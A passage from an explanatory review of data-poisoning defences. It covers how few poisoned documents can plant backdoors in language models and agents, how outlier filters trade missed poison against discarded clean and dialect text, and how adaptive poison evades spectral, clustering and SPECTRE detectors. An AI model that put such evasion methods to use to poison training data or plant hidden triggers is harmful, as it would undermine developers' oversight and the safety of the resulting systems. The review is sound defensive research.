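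The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be a very large amount of text for a large model.

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, precision falls as datasets grow, because more clean documents are flagged while the number of poisoned ones stays the same. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if each has about 1,000 tokens. A test with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 2.6 million clean documents to find at most 250 poisoned ones, a precision of about 1 in 10,000.

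Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where they planted a trigger that made a chat model answer harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

These were simple behaviours, and a perplexity filter would probably catch documents full of random gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not check whether backdoors planted in pre-training would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. Additional training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

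Later studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being planted. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model 161 times to plant a hidden harmful action. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, and no backdoor worked with fewer than 750, even when those made up almost half of the data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned models' pre-training data, then used clean data to train the models as software agents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the dataset, the harmful action appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

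The percentage of poisoned examples can also matter more than their number. Draganov and colleagues' attack, which spreads admiration for a target through ordinary-looking answers, worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can even strengthen the effect. This depended on the clean data being sequences of numbers, and the effect vanished when general instructions replaced all of the sequences. Where dilution helps the attacker, a filter that removes only part of the poison could strengthen the attack.

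The number of poisoned documents an attack needs also determines how good a filter has to be. If 250 gibberish documents are enough and 100 are too few, a filter that catches just over 60% of 250 documents defeats the attack. But a poisoner who expects that filter can submit 625 documents so that about 250 get through, and one who expects a true-positive rate of 99% can submit 25,000.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need a true-positive rate close to 100%, but some of their results suggest that a less complete filter could still help a lot. When they cut the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.01%, as a filter with a true-positive rate of 90% would, the attack's success rate fell from 20% of prompts to 0.8%. That comparison used only one training run at each level and the weaker of their two triggers. The stronger trigger worked on about 93% of prompts at a poisoned share of 0.1%.

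### Rules that remove a fixed amount

Some tests produce false positives by design, such as the spectral-signature test, which removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples from every class. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 5,000 clean images, and a poisoner adds 500 images to one of them. A defender who guesses that number correctly removes 750 images from each class, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of those are poisoned, so the defender loses at least 7,000 clean images, 14% of the clean set. If nobody had poisoned the data, the same setting would remove 7,500 clean images.

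In the experiments by Tran and colleagues, average accuracy hardly changed after removals of this kind, probably because thousands of similar photographs remained in each class. However, average accuracy barely reflects failures on rare types of image. If one type makes up 0.1% of the test set, a model that can no longer recognise it loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

A detector can instead flag nothing unless the data look suspicious. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, applied such a rule to activation clustering, flagging the smaller cluster in a class only if it held at most 35% of the class. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the rule flagged nothing in three of five training runs, but flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of the 50,000 images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a defender who trained once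 could have seen either result. On clean chest X-rays, the rule raised no false alarms in any run.

The 35% limit also caused the test to miss heavy poisoning. When Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, about 5,000 relabelled images joined a class that already had 5,000. The poison made up about half of the class, so neither cluster was small enough to flag. The test flagged no images in any of the five runs, while the backdoor worked on 97% of test images.

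For some kinds of poison, no threshold is satisfactory. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) tested spectral signatures on a code-completion model whose training data they had poisoned in several ways. For most kinds of poison, removing about 3% of the data caught 80% of the poisoned files, and 62% to 82% of the removed files were poisoned. Catching the last few poisoned files was sometimes much harder, and for one kind of poison it required removing 85% of the data.

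The exception was an attack in which a harmless-looking comment indicates which nearby words the model should copy into its suggestion. Catching 80% of the poisoned files meant removing about 60% of the training data according to the paper's text, or 67% according to its results table. Only 3% of the removed files were poisoned, compared with about 2.5% of the whole dataset, so the score was barely better than deleting files at random. However, the attack was fairly weak at a similar poisoning rate, succeeding at most 23% of the time in preliminary tests with 2% of the data poisoned.

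### Thresholds from a clean reference set

A defender who has a set of examples known to be clean can use it to control the false-positive rate. The standard method gives each new example x a conformal p-value, which compares its anomaly score with those of n clean reference examples:

p(x) = (1 + number of reference examples that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

If there are 999 reference examples and four of them score at least as high as x, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A low p-value means few clean examples look as unusual as x.

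If x is clean and comes from the same source as the reference examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it gets a p-value of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. This holds whatever the data look like and however poor the score is, although a useless score will catch only about 1% of the poison. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) splits the clean set in two, using one half to fit the score and the other to rank new examples. If the same examples were used for both, they might look more ordinary than new clean examples because the score was fitted to them.

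A false-positive rate of 1% still means 100,000 false alarms in 10 million documents. The defender may therefore prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged examples that are clean. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Choose a limit q for the false discovery rate, such as 10%.
2. Sort the p-values of all m examples from smallest to largest.
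3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no greater than kq/m.
4. Flag the k examples with the smallest p-values.

With 1,000 examples and q at 10%, the limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.0001. Suppose the table lists the five smallest p-values, and all the larger ones are above their limits.

| k | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
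| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |

The largest k that meets its limit is 4, so the procedure flags the first four examples, including the second, which does not meet its own limit. The procedure allows more false alarms when it flags more examples.

All the p-values depend on the same reference set, so they are not independent. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below q on average. But the dependence invalidates some other methods, including Fisher's, which combines all the p-values to test whether a dataset contains any outliers. With three times as many new examples as reference examples, a version of Fisher's test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so about 20% of the time.

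Finding rare poison requires a very large reference set, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Suppose the defender has 9,999 clean documents and wants to find 250 poisoned ones among 10 million, with q at 10%. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.0001, and the procedure will flag documents with that value only if there are at least 10,000 of them. Even if every poisoned document outscored the whole reference set, only about 1,000 clean documents would do so by chance, giving 1,250 in total, so the procedure would flag nothing. To flag as few as 250 documents, the defender would need at least 399,999 clean ones for reference.

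The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets, while a developer usually has just one. With 999 reference examples and a p-value threshold of 0.01, the false-positive rate typically falls between 0.7% and 1.3%, depending on which examples are in the set. A developer with an unlucky set would get 130,000 false alarms in 10 million documents instead of 100,000, and could not tell. Bates and colleagues offer an adjusted p-value whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 95%, but it can miss more outliers.

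### When the reference set is wrong

These methods assume that the reference examples are clean and come from the same source as the clean part of the new data. A developer who has to filter an untrusted dataset may not have such examples.

Suppose 50 of the 999 reference examples contain the same kind of poison the defender is looking for. About half of them will score higher than a typical poisoned example, giving that example a p-value of about 0.026, which is too high to be flagged at a threshold of 0.01. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that accidental contamination usually makes the test flag fewer clean examples than its threshold allows, but also miss more of the bad ones.

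A poisoner could produce the opposite error by planting reference examples with very low scores. Doubling the size of the reference set this way would roughly halve the p-values of unusual clean examples, which would raise the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.01 to about 2%.

Bashari and colleagues found that cleaning the reference set by deleting its highest-scoring examples can push the false-positive rate above its limit, because this removes unusual clean examples and leaves the set too ordinary. A better method was to have a person label a small number of the highest-scoring examples, such as 50, and remove only the actual outliers.

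Finding a reference set from the same source can be as hard as finding a clean one. Developers probably trust edited prose most, such as encyclopaedia articles and published books. A web crawl also contains forum posts, song lyrics, recipes and text by people writing in their second language. If the developer uses edited prose as the reference, legitimate text of these kinds will get low p-values, and the limit on false positives will not apply to it.

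Some methods guarantee a limit on missed poison instead of on false positives. CASCADE uses suspected poison as its reference set, so its theorem limits the share of poisoned pairs it misses, and its false-positive rate has to be measured by experiment. The theorem assumes that the reference examples resemble the rest of the poison, which is questionable because the method picks the pairs that look most suspicious. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) likewise proves a limit on missed poison but only measures false positives.

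Even with a perfect reference set, the guaranteed false-positive rate applies to clean data as a whole, not to each group within it. Suppose a dialect makes up 2% of a clean dataset, and the test flags 30% of the dialect's text but only 0.4% of everything else. The overall false-positive rate is about 1%, which meets a 1% guarantee even though removing the flagged text would discard almost a third of the dialect.

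### Why models need rare examples

Models may need rare examples as well as common patterns, which makes losing those examples more serious. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, explains why. In his sense, a model memorises an example if it predicts the example's label after training with it but probably would not after training without it. Memorising one odd case looks like a fault because it seems to teach the model nothing general.

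Feldman argues that many real datasets have a long tail, meaning that a large share of their data belongs to types that are each very rare. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and a tenth of all data belongs to 1,000 rare types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. By chance, about 368 of these types will appear in the training set exactly once. Each will probably turn up again in use, and the model can learn about it only from that single example. If an outlier test deletes all 368 examples, the model will have no examples of types that make up about 3.7% of its later inputs.

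A model can't identify in advance which one-off examples are useful. An unusual image labelled "bird" might be the only picture of a rare species, or it might be a mislabelled fish. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, concludes that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable at training time. An anomaly score therefore can't separate them reliably without outside information.

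How much this reduces accuracy in practice is less certain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and language support the theory, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. It also warns that memorisation can hurt a model when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare features may also help a model handle new combinations of them.

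### Dialects and minorities in filtered text

The best evidence about whose text gets removed comes from filters that developers already apply to web text. These filters are designed to remove offensive or low-quality writing, not poison, so their error rates don't apply directly to outlier tests. But they show that a filter that seems neutral can remove some groups' text much more often than others'.

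*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in twelve training corpora. One of them, C4, exists in versions with and without a filter that deletes any page containing a word from a blocklist. The filter removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those that a classifier identified as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604).

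Native speakers who checked samples of the documents the classifier had picked out often found no features of the dialect, and some documents were just lists of search terms and musicians' names. The exact loss is therefore uncertain. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white American English than African American Language, particularly in social media posts and song lyrics.

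Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed the filters described in 55 technical reports on language models and tested their effects. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups less visible in the data.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four such filters on sentences from a web crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans. A list of slurs, however, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

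Two annotators judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases where the automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the filters' ordinary precision. All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that one of the safety classifiers tested by Stranisci and colleagues flagged for toxicity or harmful portrayals of groups.

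A perplexity score could easily have the same problem. If the underlying language model was trained mostly on standard English, text in dialect will get higher scores even when it is clean. A developer can check for this by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each known group, but this is harder for groups that nobody has thought to label.

### Deletion, down-weighting, review and quarantine

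A developer doesn't have to delete every flagged example. The table compares four responses to the flags in the 10-million-document example. None of them removes the two or three poisoned documents that the test missed.

| Response | Effect on the 248 flagged poisoned documents | Effect on the 100,000 flagged clean documents | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Gone | Gone | None |
| Train at one-tenth weight | Weakened | Weakened | None |
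| Human review | Gone if reviewers recognise them | Mostly kept | About 1,700 hours at a minute each |
| Quarantine | Held back | Held back until someone releases them | Can wait |

Deleting flagged data is worthwhile if the poison in it would do more harm than the clean data would do good. At a precision of 1 in 400, the average poisoned document must do about 400 times as much harm as the average flagged clean document does good. This condition may well hold if the clean documents are ordinary web pages, since one more adds almost nothing. It is less likely to hold if they are the few surviving texts in a dialect, or part of a small dataset that specialists labelled by hand.

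Down-weighting multiplies an example's loss by a number below one to reduce its influence on training. This keeps some of the benefit of rare clean examples, but also some of the poison's effect. At one-tenth weight, 248 poisoned documents might act like about 25 ordinary ones, well below the 100 that were too few in the gibberish experiment. This is a guess, because training on documents at a tenth of the weight is not the same as training on a tenth as many. Down-weighting may also prevent the model from learning a rare type of example that appears only once. Hu and colleagues mention giving less weight to anonymous web text as a possible defence. This requires no anomaly score, but it would also down-weight a lot of honest informal writing.

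Human review can save the unusual but correct examples, and the time it takes depends almost entirely on precision. Reading 100,000 documents at a minute each would take one person about ten months of full-time work. At a precision of 50%, the reviewer would have only about 500 documents to read, which would take a day. Bates and colleagues cite the effort of following up false alarms as a reason to control the false discovery rate. Reviewing similar examples in groups can also save time, as with the mosaic of stop signs in the activation-clustering experiments.

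Reviewers make mistakes too. The two annotators in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85% of their decisions, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They were judging visible content, whereas a reviewer shown a correctly labelled X-ray with a very faint pattern in it has no reason to reject it.

Quarantine means keeping flagged examples out of training without deleting them. The model being trained still misses the clean examples flagged by mistake, just as it would if they were deleted. But the developer can later restore a whole source after checking where it came from, or review the groups that lost the most data first. If the finished model turns out to have a backdoor anyway, the quarantined examples may help investigators identify the trigger and search for poisoned documents that the test missed.

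## When the poisoner knows the test

Suppose someone wants the weather service's model to forecast warmer afternoons and knows that the service deletes readings more than three standard deviations from 24 °C. They can enter false readings of 32 °C, which are 2.7 standard deviations away and so aren't deleted. If these make up 5% of the data, they raise the average by 0.4 degrees. The threshold limits how wrong each reading can be, but not how many false readings there are or whether they all err in the same direction.

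Security researchers use the term "adaptive attack" for poisoning designed with knowledge of the test it will face. Such an attack targets the second premise of the argument for outlier tests, that a score the defender can compute will reveal the difference between harmful and clean data. Some of the poison described earlier was adaptive. Draganov and colleagues, for example, removed every visible reference to their target from the poisoned answers. But most of the good results for outlier tests came from poison designed without regard to the test, so they are weak evidence of how well the tests work against adaptive attacks.

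### Five scores against an informed attacker

In the best-known experiment on this question, Koh and colleagues tested five scores (centre distance, slab, subspace, loss and nearest neighbour) as filters on the training data for linear classifiers. The defender removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class and trained on the rest. The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, choosing examples that would pass the filters and still raise the classifier's error.

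On the Enron emails, the classifier's error rate in telling spam from legitimate mail rose from 3% to 24%. The Enron training set has about 4,100 emails, and roughly 124 poisoned ones were enough to cause that increase. On the IMDB film reviews, the error rate in telling positive reviews from negative ones rose from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks, designed without the tests in mind, failed against the same defences.

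Although the defender deleted more data in total than the attacker had added, the tests failed because they mostly ranked the wrong examples highest. The attacker had placed the poisoned examples close together, where each one makes the others look normal.

A defender could respond by building a better model of clean data, ideally one that gives the exact probability of every possible example. Koh and colleagues are sceptical of this, noting that for many common distributions, including bell-shaped ones, even a perfect model would not stop a poisoner from substantially shifting the statistics of the data.

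In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, the bad points were as far from the centre as typical clean ones. If the clean data follow a bell curve with equal variance in every direction, points at the same distance from the centre are equally probable. Even a perfect model of the clean data would therefore assign each bad point about the same probability as a typical clean one, although ten thousand such points in the same direction would be extremely improbable.

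The attacks did much less damage on two image datasets, MNIST (the digits 1 and 7) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). Koh and colleagues had studied the difference between the datasets the year before.

### A limit on the worst attack

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one, because the number of possible attacks is practically unlimited. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated a certificate, an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack could do against a particular filter on a particular dataset.

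Their defender keeps only examples in a permitted region, which the centre-distance and slab scores define, and then fits a linear classifier. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds poison equal to a share ε of the clean data. The argument for the limit has three steps:

1. If the classifier has not overfitted, its average loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training data.
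2. The loss on the clean training data cannot exceed the loss on the clean and poisoned data together, because no example has a negative loss.
3. Training finds the classifier with the lowest total loss. Its total is therefore no higher than that of any other classifier θ, including one that nobody would actually use.

Each poisoned example must lie in the permitted region, so it adds at most the highest loss that θ has there. This gives

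worst-case loss ≤ average loss of θ on clean data + ε × highest loss of θ on any permitted example

Suppose some classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.02 on the clean data, and no permitted example has a loss above 0.2. If ε is 30%, the worst-case loss is at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error is at most 8%. But if the permitted region contains examples with a loss of 10, the limit is 0.32 even when ε is only 3%.

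The calculation searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit. It also produces an attack. On the two image datasets, this attack raised training loss very close to the limit, so the limit there was not much higher than necessary.

The table gives the highest error that Steinhardt and colleagues' attacks achieved. In the third column, the filter uses the true centre of each class. In the last, it uses centres estimated from the poisoned data.

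| Dataset | No poison | True centres | Estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7, 30% poison | 1% | 4% or less | 40% |
| Dogfish, 30% poison | 1% | 4% or less | 22% |
| IMDB, 3% poison | 12% | 23% | not tested |

With the true centres, the certified limits on error were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish. These limits are low because the classes in both datasets are far apart compared with the spread within each class. If the centres of the 1s and 7s are 10 units apart and every permitted example lies within 3 units of its own centre, an attacker can't put an image labelled "7" near the 1s.

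Each film review has 89,527 coordinates, one for each word, and most of the words have little to do with the reviewer's opinion. Those words spread the clean reviews far apart, so the distance threshold has to be large, while the centres of the two classes are close together. A poisoned review can therefore move far in the thousands of directions that the slab score doesn't measure.

The last column is more realistic, since a defender rarely knows the true centres. Poison concentrated in one place pulls the centre of its class towards it and rotates the line that the slab score uses. The attacker can then place examples well outside the region the true centres would allow. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with 5% poison or less, but they concluded that filters fitted to suspect data seem more vulnerable and harder to analyse.

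Computing the certificate requires clean data, so it can help people choose a defence for known datasets but doesn't guarantee protection for a new one. The certificate also requires that the filter keep the clean examples that are important for training the classifier. This condition is hard to meet, since Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate the filter with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which would discard at least 30% of it.

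The loss must also be convex, so that training always reaches the best solution. This rules out neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training towards a poor solution, and step 3 would then fail. The certificate covers only overall error, so it does not rule out a backdoor.

### Backdoors that the representations hardly reveal

Tests on a neural network's representations depend on the separability assumption. Earlier researchers had broken it by controlling the training process. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* whether someone who can only supply training data could break it too.

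They designed poison that a network cannot fit by relying on the trigger alone, so the network's representations of poisoned images also reflect the images' ordinary content. They then tested four defences on CIFAR-10: spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn. SCAn, a 2021 method, checks whether the representations in a class form one group or two. The poisoner mislabelled 150 images, 0.3% of the dataset. The trigger was either a faint picture blended into the whole image or a set of small patches. The table gives the share of mislabelled images that each defence found, averaged over three runs.

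| Defence | Blended, ordinary | Blended, adapted | Patches, ordinary | Patches, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 94.7% | 0% |

The adaptation weakened SPECTRE the most. After SPECTRE filtered the data, the ordinary blended backdoor worked on 5.7% of test images, the adapted version on 69% and the adapted patches on 95%. Activation clustering found nothing in any of the four cases, so its failure is not evidence that adaptation matters. The comparison favoured the defences, because Qi and colleagues trained each network both with and without random changes to the training images and reported whichever gave better detection.

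Adapting the blended backdoor to evade detection made it less effective. Without any defence, the adapted version worked on 76.5% of test images, compared with 89% for the ordinary one. The adapted attacks also needed two to three times as many altered images in total. When Qi and colleagues strengthened the disguise far enough that SPECTRE detected nothing, the blended backdoor's success rate without a defence fell to 74%, and at the strongest setting they tried it was 56.5%.

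The disguise worked only for modest amounts of poison. It began to fail at 1,000 mislabelled images, because the trigger then appeared so often that the network learned a strong response to it anyway. Using less poison was not enough by itself to avoid detection, since SPECTRE found 84% of the ordinary blended images even when there were only 50.

When Qi and colleagues used the true status of each image to draw the best straight boundary between clean and poisoned representations, the two groups were much closer than usual but still not identical. The first premise, that poisoned data differs from clean data, therefore held under this attack, but the defender could not find the difference without already knowing which images were poisoned.

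The results also depend on the network. Those in the table came from a small one, with about 270,000 parameters. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper by much of the same team, repeated the tests with a network of 11.2 million parameters. SPECTRE then found 90% of the adapted blended images and 78% of the adapted patched ones, and after retraining, the backdoors worked on less than 4% of test images. The other three defences still did badly, although spectral signatures found about half of the blended images.

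That recovery was not reliable. On German traffic-sign photographs, SPECTRE found none of the adapted poison with the same larger network. In the first paper, it also found none on CIFAR-10 with two other networks whose representations are much longer than the small network's, so length alone does not explain the improvement. A defender can try several networks, but has no obvious way to tell which one has separated the groups.

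### Training a model to pull the groups apart

The defences in the table train a network in the ordinary way and rely on the poison standing out. Qi and colleagues argue that this wastes the defender's advantage of acting after the poisoner has committed to the data. The defender can do anything with that data, including training a network solely to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

Their method, confusion training, needs a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean. It works as follows:

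1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training on a mixture of suspect images and trusted images. Give the trusted images random wrong labels, choose new ones at every step, and give these images more weight than the suspect ones.
3. Discard the suspect images that the network now fits worst, and repeat step 2 on the rest for several rounds.
4. Flag each suspect image whose given label the network still predicts.

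The wrong labels stop the network from linking ordinary features to labels, so it no longer recognises a clean frog as a frog. Changing the labels at every step prevents the network from memorising them. No trusted image contains the trigger, so the link between the trigger and the poisoner's label survives. This reverses the usual loss score, because the suspicious examples are now the ones the network fits well.

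With 2,000 trusted images and the larger network, confusion training found nearly all the poison that had evaded the other defences.

| Adapted poison | Poison found | Clean images flagged | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended | 96.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 96.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Traffic signs, blended | 98.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, patches | 94.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

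False positives are still a problem when poison is rare. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a test with the rates in the first row flags about 144 poisoned images and 1,745 clean ones, a precision of about 8%.

The share of clean images wrongly flagged rises quickly as the trusted set shrinks. With 250 trusted images, the method flagged 21.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images in the blended case and 17.2% in the patched case, and it found 92.7% and 84.3% of the poison. Even on a dataset with no poison, it flagged 12.5% of the images. Qi and colleagues point out that the retrained classifiers still had an average accuracy of more than 91%, though they could still fail on rare types of image.

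The trusted images don't need labels, because the network from step 1 can supply approximate ones, but they must be free of the trigger. If marked images got into the trusted set, their random labels would weaken the link that the method relies on. Qi and colleagues suggest that a defender could take their own photographs, which is practical for 2,000 small images of animals and vehicles but harder for a varied collection of text.

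*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presents a second method of this kind, which needs 1,000 unlabelled trusted images in the paper's experiments. It trains a network to give nearly equal outputs for every class on trusted images, and to do the reverse on suspect images. For clean suspect images, the two effects roughly cancel because these images resemble the trusted ones. For poisoned images, the second effect is not cancelled, so they end up with a different loss from the clean ones.

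This simple version works badly when poison is rare or the network learns the backdoor slowly. So Pan and colleagues added a small network that picks out the most suspicious images in each batch, and applied the second lesson only to those.

Unlike many older methods, ASSET also doesn't need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It assumes only that less than half of it is poisoned, fits a bell curve to the half with the lowest losses, and flags images that are extremely improbable under that curve.

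Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven other methods in 56 settings, and only ASSET worked reliably in all of them. Some settings used self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns from images without labels. Older methods adapted to this case found less than 26% of the poison on average. ASSET was also the only method to detect a clean-label attack whose trigger closely resembles the ordinary features of the class it targets.

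Confusion training missed that attack because it depends on random labels breaking the link between ordinary features and their labels while leaving the link between the trigger and its label intact. When the trigger is made of something like ordinary features, the random labels break both links.

The two teams also disagree about how reliable confusion training is. Pan and colleagues found that its success depended heavily on its settings and varied with the amount of poison. Qi and colleagues report that it worked at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, with only a slight drop at the lowest rate, although it often failed with two of the four network designs they tried. Each team was comparing its own method with others, and a method tends to perform best when the people using it know how to tune it.

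Pan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think that a good detector always exists. The lowest error that any detector can achieve is

lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

The total variation distance is 0 when clean and poisoned examples follow the same distribution and 1 when the two distributions never produce the same example. A trigger that never occurs in clean data makes the distance 1, so a detector that makes no mistakes is possible.

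This argument supports the first premise but gives little support to the second. A perfect detector may exist even if the defender has no way to find it, as the adapted poison on CIFAR-10 illustrates. The distance is also less than 1 if the trigger occurs naturally, as sunglasses do in photographs of faces.

### What counts as a fair test

Stopping an attack designed against a different defence is a weaker test than it may seem. The adapted poison in Qi and colleagues' experiments was designed to defeat tests based on separate representations. Confusion training doesn't depend on that separation, so its success shows that the attack doesn't defeat every detector, but not how confusion training would perform against poison designed to defeat it.

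Qi and colleagues tested confusion training, one of the two newer methods, against attacks aimed at it and describe it as quite robust. Pan and colleagues' evaluation of the other, ASSET, includes attempts to evade it. This is better evidence than most outlier tests have. However, people who want their method to succeed may not look as hard for its weaknesses as an opponent would. The older defences looked nearly perfect in their designers' own experiments, and the most damaging results in this field came from researchers who set out to break defences.

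Weak attacks can make a poor filter look good. On the IMDB reviews, Steinhardt and colleagues found that adding examples with flipped labels failed against a filter that used the true class centres, while their own attack nearly doubled the error. A developer who had tested only flipped labels would have approved the filter. Koh and colleagues therefore argue that defences need testing "against attackers that are specifically geared to evade them".

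One could reasonably object that these attackers know too much. Steinhardt and colleagues assume an attacker who has the entire clean training set, which few real poisoners would have. They reply that security engineers consider relying on secrecy poor practice, and that determined attackers can often work out how a system operates. The objection is weaker for the backdoor experiments, because Qi and colleagues' poisoner only has to get altered images into the dataset. An attacker who knows that a developer uses a published test can also practice evading it on public data.

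Poison adapted to evade one kind of test may still fail against another kind of defense. Neural attention distillation, a repair method that retrains a finished network using clean images, cut the success rate of the adapted blended backdoor to 9.5% and of the adapted patches to 19.5%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 92% to 81%.

A developer could therefore use several different kinds of defence, so that a poisoner has to evade all of them at once. This narrows the poisoner's choices, but the false positives add up. Two tests that each flag a different 5% of the clean data will together flag 10% of it.

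## Poison with no mark on any single example

Combining filters does not help if no poisoned example looks unusual on its own. Every filter described so far keeps or removes examples one at a time, even when it uses the whole dataset to estimate what is normal. But the first premise of the argument for outlier tests implies only that poisoned examples differ from clean ones as a group.

Suppose someone overwrites one toss in 25 with a head in a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses. The share of heads rises from 50% to 52%. By the formula that Pan and colleagues give for the lowest possible error, the best guess from one toss about whether it comes from the altered record is wrong 49% of the time. The total number of heads is much better evidence. A fair record has about 5,000 heads, give or take 50, and the altered one has about 5,200, so a guess that uses 5,100 as the dividing line is wrong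 only about 2% of the time.

A defender can detect the tampering from the total but can't tell which tosses are false. The 400 planted heads look exactly like the other 4,800, so any score used to pick which heads to delete will have a precision of about 8%.

A filter that checks each training example separately is an example-by-example test. Counting the heads is a whole-dataset test. It shows whether the dataset as a whole differs from a reference (here, a fair coin), but not which examples are poisoned.

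### Triggers that are ordinary features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that defenders should not think of backdoored images as outliers. Robust statistics relies on assumptions about the clean data, such as a limit on their variance, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, the paper argues, a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature that some images in a class share.

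They give two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the original labels, which were all correct. Cats in hats are rare but plausible. The trained model then became more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. In the second, they did not change the training data. Ordinary photographs labelled "tennis ball" had made the model so sensitive to tennis balls that adding one to another picture could change its prediction. This sensitivity meets most definitions of a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

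If this is right, every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is how well models do, on average, on examples with the feature when k of their training examples have it. One more photograph of a rare dog breed may improve a model's answers on that breed a lot, while one more photograph with grass in it changes almost nothing. A successful trigger must be strong at some value of k, because the model does not respond to it without poison and responds reliably with enough of it.

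Their method looks for a group of examples that have this effect on one another:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts how well a model does on it from which other examples the model trained on.
3. Search for a group whose members help one another much more than the rest of the data helps them.
4. Repeat the search from random starting points and for several group sizes. Score each example by how often it appears in the groups found, and remove the highest-scoring 10%.

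They tested it on eight backdoors in CIFAR-10. For four of them, the table gives accuracy on images with the trigger, so a high figure means the backdoor no longer works. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Poison | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
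| Wrong labels, 1.5% of the dataset | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
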